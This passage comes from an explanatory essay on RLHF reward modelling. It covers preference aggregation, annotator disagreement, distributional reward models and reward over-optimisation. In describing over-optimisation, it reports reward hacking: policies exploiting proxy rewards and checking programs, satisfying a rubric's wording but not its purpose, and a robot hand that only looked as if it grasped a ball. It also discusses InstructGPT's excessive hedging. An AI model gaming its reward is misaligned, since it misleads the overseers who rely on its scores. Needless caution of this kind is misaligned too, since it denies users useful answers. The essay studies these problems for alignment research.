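A response's Borda score is the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly chosen alternative. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response, minimising the pairwise loss ranks responses by Borda score. At the minimum, the loss's upward and downward pushes on each response's score balance, so the response's average predicted chance of winning equals the share of comparisons it actually wins. That predicted average rises with the response's own score, so a response that wins more often must have a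 higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

Under this rule, the outcome between A and B can depend on which other responses the annotators compared. Suppose C is a copy of B with a typing error. The 60 people who prefer A rank the three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

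| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Adding C, an inferior copy of B, gives B the highest Borda score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B and 60% of people still prefer A. If every pair comes up equally often, the scores that minimise the loss put B about 0.31 above A, whereas A was 0.405 above B without C. The order reverses because C gives B an opponent it always beats.

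Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so a ranking like InstructGPT's, with four to nine responses, could contain near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. The correction depends on how one chooses to measure similarity between texts.

If developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, the reward model instead ranks responses by how many others they beat in these votes, which is called the Copeland rule. A beats both B and C, so it comes first again. Developers usually take the vote to reduce noise, but here it determines which response the policy learns to produce.

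The Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, which can be seen as rewarding either compromise or blandness. The Borda count also gives voters a reason to lie. If the 60 people who prefer A claimed to like C better than B, B's Borda score would fall to 40%, and A would win with 60%. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but users whose feedback trains a model they rely on might.

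Disagreement doesn't always distort the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pairwise loss ranks responses by their average value to people if people's departures from the average opinion are independent and have the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. The distribution is not the same when some responses divide people more than others, as information about the Pell Grant does.

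In general, no method can recover average values from comparisons alone. A 50–50 vote is equally consistent with a population that doesn't care and one split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that under certain conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to distinguish these populations, because they show which preferences occur together in the same person. Pooling single labels anonymously loses that information.

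Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, skips the reward scores and trains the policy so that its responses win at least half of comparisons with those of any rival policy. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, without a KL penalty, this gives the best possible worst-case guarantee for average value when the method uses only anonymous comparisons. But the guarantee still allows large losses if people choose very consistently. In the 60/40 example, the method would produce A every time, with or without the copy of B, because A wins every contest. It is less sensitive to duplicates, but it doesn't account for how strongly the minority feels.

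### Whether to drop contested pairs

A simpler response to disagreement is to train only on pairs where annotators agree. The reward model learns little from a contested pair anyway. If two responses start with equal scores, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap, averaged over the labels, has magnitude 0.45 for a 95–5 pair and 0.1 for a 60–40 pair. But contested pairs also keep the gap small. Without them, a reward model may learn from the clear cases that more detail is always better and apply this where people are divided.

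Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter labels generally hurt the reward model's accuracy. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used comparisons from the same summarisation data that had more than one annotator, such as one where all 22 annotators chose the same summary and another where 22 annotators split 11 to 11. From these they made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One set had the comparisons with the highest agreement, one had those with the lowest, one had a range of agreement similar to the original data's, and one was selected at random.

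The reward model trained on the full range of agreement was the most accurate on new comparisons and improved fastest. The model trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst, as expected, since its labels were close to coin flips. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order.

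| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor argue that high agreement usually means an obvious difference in quality, so a reward model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial features. The correlations for coherence and relevance fit this argument, but the model trained on the highest-agreement pairs did best on factual consistency. Averaged over the four qualities, the correlation was 0.63 for the random selection and about 0.57 for both the full range and the highest agreement.

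They also used each reward model to train a small summarisation model. The reward model trained on the full range of agreement levels gave the highest ROUGE scores before overfitting set in, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs gave the worst, although ROUGE is a poor measure of summary quality. All four training sets were the same size, so the experiment shows which comparisons are worth collecting on a fixed budget. Dropping contested pairs from an existing dataset would also reduce the amount of data.

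NVIDIA's results point the other way, since removing pairs with widely spread judgements improved its best pairwise reward model's score on RewardBench. The benchmarks may partly explain the difference. A benchmark needs a correct answer for every pair, so its makers often leave out pairs that people disagree about. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), annotators initially agreed on 63% of comparisons between long research reports, and on about 85% after discussion. The makers discarded pairs that still had no consensus, since each report might have its own advantages. Discarding them is sensible for a test of accuracy, but a reward model could score well on such a test and still assign high confidence to one response where people are divided.

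Automatic filters carry a further risk because they compare labels with the choices of existing models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) started with tens of millions of public preference pairs and, in one step, kept about 5 million whose labels matched the choices of both a trusted reward model and either language-model judges or the project's current best reward model. This can remove many wrong labels without further human work. But such a filter cannot distinguish a correct label that reflects an unusual preference from a mistake, and each new reward model trained this way would make that preference rarer in the data.

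### Several labels per pair

If each pair has several labels, the loss can use the share of votes as a soft label instead of only the majority's choice. This limits the reward gap. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) applies soft labels to four datasets with roughly 8,000 to 40,000 pairs each, and compares the usual pairwise loss with training on majority labels and with reward models that predict a spread of scores.

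Soft labels alone may not be enough to teach a reward model to recognise contested pairs. Training on every label separately has the same effect as training on the vote shares, except that pairs with more labels count for more. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, training on every label didn't make the reward model any better at recognising new contested pairs. A single score for each response also can't distinguish a pair that everyone finds equal from one where half the people prefer each response, since the difference in scores should be zero in both cases.

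### Reward models that predict a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response, to reflect how differently people might value it. In one version, the distribution is normal, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a beats b is

P(a beats b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Another version predicts the probability of each of several evenly spaced scores. The spread represents disagreement, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

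The researchers tested both versions on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion they used. The researchers then used pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into producing harmful content.

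| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate probabilities, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
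| Separate probabilities, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the value that a response's score would exceed 99% of the time, which is μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution. Suppose a harmful answer does well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its cautious score is −3.7, compared with −0.7 for the refusal.

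Caution reduced the preference for harmful responses by up to half compared with the ordinary model trained on both kinds of label. Siththaranjan and colleagues say caution doesn't hurt accuracy on harmless prompts, but both cautious models were about 2 points less accurate on helpfulness than the ordinary model. Predicting a distribution without caution increased the preference for harmful responses. The researchers tested only the reward models, so the effect on a finished chatbot is uncertain.

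Their models detected the mixture of objectives. For the normal version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when all the labels were about helpfulness and 77% when all were about harmlessness, but only 53% when the two were combined. A team could use this figure to detect that its annotators were applying different standards, even if nobody had recorded which standard each person used.

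Zhang and colleagues extended the normal-distribution version to use ties and preference strengths. In their model, an annotator calls a tie if the two scores differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if they differ by more. This lets the reward model learn the spread from the mix of labels. If two responses have the same mean score and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90% of annotators should call a tie. With a standard deviation of 2, only 20% should, while 45% should significantly prefer one response or the other.

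Each reward model was tested on how well it could tell contested pairs from agreed ones, using AUROC. This is the probability that a contested pair gets a higher estimate of disagreement than an agreed pair, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
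| Pairwise, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Normal distribution, winners only | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Normal distribution, ties and strengths | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Probabilities of ratings 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Using ties and strengths made contested pairs easier to find without reducing accuracy. But an AUROC of about 0.6 is modest, so a team that used these estimates to drop contested pairs would also drop many agreed ones. The estimates might be more useful for choosing which pairs to send to more annotators.

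Even when a reward model predicts a distribution, its training may treat opposing preferences as mistakes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes such a model, trained on responses graded "good", "normal" or "bad". If one annotator grades a pair of responses good and normal and another grades them good and bad, the method keeps both judgements because they agree on the order, but it filters out labels that contradict the order of the pair. It can therefore represent disagreement about how much better a response is, but not a 60/40 split over which response is better.

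### Estimating disagreement with a language model

Collecting several human labels for every pair is expensive. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimated disagreement by asking a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge each pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers. They turned the ten judgements into a margin for the pairwise loss:

m = |number of votes for the first response − 5| / 5

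A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, a vote of 8 to 2 gives 0.6, and an even split gives 0. Adding the margin makes training push the two responses' scores further apart when the judgements agree more.

To test this, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several right answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 with a single right answer, it barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799. The largest gains came on two datasets that the reward model hadn't been trained on, where the correlation rose from 0.377 to 0.488.

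The test used only 106 pairs, so a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.06, as large as the gain. Three people's guesses about what others would prefer are also a rough substitute for a real vote. A language model's uncertainty may not match disagreement between people, either. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on this is mixed and that synthetic judgements could misrepresent some groups of users.

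When annotators split evenly on a pair, the margin is 0 and the loss still pushes the recorded winner's score up, whereas a soft label would bring the two scores together.

### Separate reward models for different groups

If annotators want different things, a developer can train more than one reward model. Results on Anthropic's data suggest how much this might help. The reward model trained only on helpfulness labels judged helpfulness 4.4 points more accurately than the one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The one trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on both. But the researchers knew which question each annotator had answered, and groups of people with different values are harder to identify.

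Halpern and colleagues describe grouping annotators by demographics or by the pattern of their choices, then training a reward model for each group. Another method uses no groups and trains a small set of reward models whose votes match those of the population. For the 60/40 pair, models with 60% of the total weight would score A higher and the rest would score B higher. A third method combines a few shared reward models in a different mixture for each user, which requires only a handful of that user's preferences.

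A developer who has trained several reward models has to decide how to use them. The chatbot could offer several responses, follow the preferences a user has stated, or pick a reward model at random for each answer. Personal reward models could narrow the range of information people see and reinforce what they already believe, so some researchers want limits on personalisation.

Giving each user their preferred version doesn't settle the disagreement when a response also affects other people. Discussing InstructGPT's labels, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the average preference may be the wrong target when annotators disagree, and that for text that mostly affects a minority group, it might be right to give more weight to annotators from that group. In the 60/40 example, if the 40 people who prefer B belong to the affected group, B wins once each of their votes counts more than 1.5 times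 as much as each of the others'. OpenAI would have had to choose that weight itself, since the comparison labels don't record who a response will affect.

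## What happens when a model is trained against the learned reward

On pairs of existing responses, InstructGPT's reward model predicted its contractors' choices about 72% of the time. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores, and it keeps changing the policy to find responses that score higher. An error that barely affects accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can therefore affect almost every response the finished model writes.

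### How small errors grow

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a variance of 1. This reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, which is close to InstructGPT's figure. Now let the policy write 1,000 responses to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. On average, the winner scores about 4.6 above the mean. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a gain is real:

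expected gain in quality = gain in score · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's quality is only about 2.3 above the mean. With two responses instead of 1,000, the winner's score is 0.8 above the mean and its quality is 0.4 above. The same reward model therefore overrates the winner by 0.4 when there are two responses and by 2.3 when there are 1,000. Choosing from more responses increases both the winner's quality and the amount by which the reward model overrates it.

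Quality still rises in this example, however hard the policy searches, but it can start to fall once the policy produces responses outside the range that annotators compared. Suppose they compared answers of 50 to 250 words, and the longer ones were usually better because they were more complete. The reward model learns that longer answers tend to win. It has no labels showing that an 800-word answer to the same question is tiresome, so the score may keep rising with every added paragraph.

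Training can also turn a slight preference shared by annotators into a strong one in the policy. Suppose annotators choose the more cautious of two otherwise equal responses 52% of the time. Minimizing the pairwise loss then produces a reward gap of log(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a cautious response by e^(0.08/0.02), or about 55. A model that initially hedged in 10% of its answers would then hedge in 86%. PPO may stop well short of that, but the shift can occur even when the reward model has learned the annotators' preference correctly.

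### InstructGPT's hedging

Something like this may explain InstructGPT's hedged answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the hedging came partly from their instruction to reward humility. The answer lists the density of the cannonball and the distance to the pumpkin among the unknowns before mentioning, in its last sentence, that the cannonball might completely obliterate the pumpkin.

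GPT-3's answer to the same question was that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and the cannonball would bounce off. A contractor choosing between the two answers should pick the hedged one. The label would record that it won, but not that it won because it wasn't absurd. If hedged answers were often the more sensible ones, the reward model could have learned to score hedging highly even if the contractors didn't care for it.

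The same habit helped on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers. When a prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the models trained with PPO tended to give truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently. The instruction to reward humility may have had the effect OpenAI wanted on hard questions but made the models too cautious on easy ones.

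Ouyang and colleagues only suspect this, and the evidence is thin. They chose the example prompts to show particular faults, didn't count how often the model hedged, and didn't train a second model on labels collected without the instruction. The model might also have learned some of its caution from the contractor-written responses used in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers thought that adversarial data collection, in which annotators look for prompts that bring out a fault and label the results, could greatly reduce the hedging.

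### The shape of over-optimisation

Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive, because it requires fresh human judgements at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring response as the winner, and set 10% aside for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimised policies against a proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

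The proxy's score kept rising as optimisation continued. The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score's gain R closely followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty). In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. In the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back at the start at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so it passed a real prediction test. The other formula can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

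Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a great deal, but repeating the same ones for four epochs didn't help. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both scores peaked at almost the same distance.

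Gao and colleagues attribute α partly to random error in the scores, as in the best-of-1,000 example, and most of β to the policy leaving the range of the training data. Collecting fresh comparisons from the latest policy should help only with the second problem. If k rounds of new comparisons divide the distance equally and the constants stay the same, the gain in their formula rises by β · d · log k. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would reach about 2.4 times the gain. They didn't test this prediction, but it suggests that OpenAI may have given up some gain by taking most of InstructGPT's comparisons from models that hadn't yet been through reinforcement learning.

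Every label in this experiment agreed with the gold model, which was correct by definition, so the curves show over-optimisation that occurs even with perfect annotators. Gao and colleagues point out that real training has a further source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between labels and what people want. They cite a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

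### What the drift penalty can and can't do

The KL penalty reduces the policy's reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. The penalty depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. In the hedging example, going from 10% to 86% adds about 1.6 to the KL divergence. At a β of 0.02, this subtracts 0.032 points of reward, but the extra hedging adds 0.061, so the penalty doesn't prevent the change.

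A larger β would limit the hedging, but also everything else the policy could learn. Ouyang and colleagues tried raising β to recover the scores on public tests that reinforcement learning had lowered. The reward on held-out prompts fell significantly, and scores on two reading-comprehension tests never fully recovered. Measuring drift from the original GPT-3 instead of the fine-tuned model made little difference.

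Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy stop sooner, much as ending training early would. It also raised the proxy score for a given distance, with no measurable gain in the gold score. They warn that this result could depend on the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, which slows drift even without an explicit penalty.

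KL divergence is also a crude measure of how much optimisation has occurred. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too loose or too strict for another.

### Human labels and the size of the dataset

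Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found the same rise and fall with real annotators. Crowd workers compared pairs of responses to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices. They then optimised a 7-billion-parameter model against it with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the model on its own best-scoring responses. People compared the resulting responses with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. The win rate rose with the reward score up to a point, then dropped. At its best, PPO raised the win rate from 44% to 55%.

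The researchers also replaced the crowd workers with GPT-4. With a single prompt, GPT-4 matched the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). But training on its labels produced no over-optimisation when the same GPT-4 prompt judged the results. Over-optimisation returned when they used a pool of 13 simulated annotators and reversed 25% of the labels at random. Most of the effect came from the reversals. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent human labels partly cause over-optimisation by making the reward model worse.

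If that is right, more consistent labels let a developer train further against the learned reward before quality drops. But the GPT-4 experiment is weak evidence that the resulting model would be better. GPT-4 both wrote the labels and judged the results, so learning its biases would have counted as an improvement. When people judged instead, the PPO model trained on GPT-4 labels won 50% of its comparisons with Davinci003, compared with 43% for the model trained on noisy simulated labels and 55% for the one trained on human choices.

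The number of comparisons also limits how far it makes sense to optimise. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

If true rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of n responses is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. A policy allowed to drift by K can do about as well as choosing the best of e^K responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this simplified model the labels give no information about any others, so more drift brings no further gain once e^K exceeds the number of responses compared.

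The formula implies that the achievable gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and squaring the number of comparisons raises the achievable gain by a factor of about 1.4. The formula predicts that the gain reaches a ceiling rather than falling, because it assumes the best possible use of the labels. The reward model in the proof gives an average score to any response the labels provide no information about. A neural network instead extends whatever pattern it has found to such responses, which is how the score of an 800-word answer can keep climbing.

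Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the best gold score each proxy could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this best score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the labels were noisy, log M did slightly better than √log M. The experiment clearly shows that returns are logarithmic or slower, but it is weaker evidence for the square root. The labels were simulated and no policy was trained, so the result could differ for human labels and PPO.

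### Length, from annotator to policy

Annotators' preference for longer responses is a good example of a shared bias because it appears at each stage of the process. In the summarisation project that preceded InstructGPT, edits that improved a summary but shortened it were preferred less often than improving edits in general. The drop was about 8 percentage points for people and 20 for the reward model, so the reward model had a stronger bias than the people did before any policy was trained on its scores.

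Policies trained on such scores write longer responses than the model they started from. Dubois and colleagues found this for the methods they tested, with both human and simulated feedback. Their annotators preferred the PPO model to Davinci003 55% of the time and ChatGPT to Davinci003 53% of the time, which would make a 7-billion-parameter model better than ChatGPT and is hard to believe. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to keep its responses under 1,000 characters. In a similar automatic evaluation without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of the time and the PPO model 44%. The automatic judge differed slightly between the two evaluations, so length may not account for the whole change, but win rates that can shift this much are a poor guide to which model is better.

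Gao and colleagues likewise mention seeing optimised policies in the InstructGPT setting give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Human comparisons at the end of training may not reveal this, because the annotators' own preference for length also affects how they judge the finished model.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. It finds the same rise and fall in quality, and the reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues fits the results well. Penalising length during training changed the trade-off between drift and win rate, but over-optimisation remained and may have got worse. Smaller models, and models allowed less drift, relied more on length as a simple cue. When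 writing more no longer raises the reward, training may instead reinforce some other feature that the labels happened to favour.

### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on test pairs, which doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often, with true values of 1, 2 and 3. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Another scores them 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong. At the first step of training, the second reward model raises the average true value 50 times as fast, because its scores are further apart. Later it will steer the policy towards the second-best response, so the accurate reward model will produce a higher average true value if training continues long enough.

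Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt, and prove that the minimum time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount scales with the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix the example above, so they put their reward models on the same scale before comparing them. The variance can still be low after rescaling if a reward model uses most of its range to separate responses that the policy rarely writes.

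The main experiment used an existing reward model as the true reward. Five other reward models were trained on its labels, differing in how many of the training prompts came with the policy's own responses instead of responses from a public dataset. A sixth was made by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the public responses |
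|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

A 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained on the squeezed scores improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward of policies trained on imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could fall.

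After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the public responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to be perfectly accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, as Razin and colleagues also note. The choice of test pairs matters too. In the table, the reward model trained only on public responses was the most accurate of the five on those responses but the least accurate on the policy's own, and policies trained against reward models of this kind tended to improve little. InstructGPT's reward model was probably better placed at the start of reinforcement learning, because most of its comparisons used responses from supervised models like the one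 that became the policy.

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't depend on their variance. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models in both best-of-n sampling and training. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts have one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on them. Each of 113 reward models also chose the best of 16 responses to problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other areas. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices.

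The link was much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 different reward models. The worst reward models on the benchmark produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that were about equally good. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models on the original RewardBench, a higher score went with worse results after reinforcement learning.

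Some of the highest-scoring reward models in the PPO experiment barely improved the policy. These reward models had started from a different language model than the policy had. Results also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own language model rather than download the finished reward model. They also found that training reward models for two epochs sometimes helped, contrary to the usual advice and to OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT.

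A benchmark can test how far apart a reward model scores answers, as well as how it ranks them. One part of RewardBench 2 does this with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, a policy might gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by correcting a mistake. Pairwise labels that force a choice between two right answers could teach the reward model to prefer one of them in this way.

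### Programs, judges and checklists

When a program can check an answer, a developer can avoid much of this by rewarding the result of the check, as Lambert says leading developers now do in mathematics. Some prompts in RewardBench 2 contain an exact constraint, such as answering without the letter u. A short program can test for this with certainty, but the leading reward model picked the one response that obeyed the constraint only 66% of the time.

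Checks can also fail. An answer can satisfy a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u, and still be useless, so Malik and colleagues read each example to make sure that obeying the constraint hadn't spoiled the response. They also verified every mathematics problem by hand, because programs that extract the final answer from a text often get it wrong. Training a policy against such a program would reward it for exploiting the program's mistakes.

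A general-purpose language model can also judge the responses, either by picking the best or by rating each one. The table compares two such judges with the best conventional reward model in the 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter network from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project. The figures are accuracies in percent, except in the row for questions with several right answers, which has its own scoring rule.

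| Skill | Skywork reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Exact constraints | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

The small network trained on pairs had the highest average, although Gemini was far better at mathematics, where judging a response means working through the problem. Both judges date from 2025, and stronger language models have appeared since. The comparison also measures only accuracy, which is a weak predictor of how well any of them would work for training a policy.

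Human and automatic judges can also work from a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. For the safety part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o apply a different rubric to each type of request, then checked every example themselves. InstructGPT's contractors were already using a simple rubric when they answered yes/no questions about each response. A yes/no answer is as coarse as a pairwise label, but the question is narrower, so two annotators who disagree about which of two answers is better overall may well agree on whether each one makes up a quotation.

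For the pumpkin question, a rubric could include a criterion that the response states the most likely outcome. InstructGPT's answer would score badly on that criterion and well on one for acknowledging uncertainty, so the result would depend on which criteria the designers chose and how they weighted them. A rubric makes these choices visible, so the designers can correct them, whereas contractors giving pairwise labels make them silently and the reward model has to infer them. A policy trained against a rubric can still learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion but not its purpose, such as by stating the likely outcome in the first sentence and hedging for the next five.
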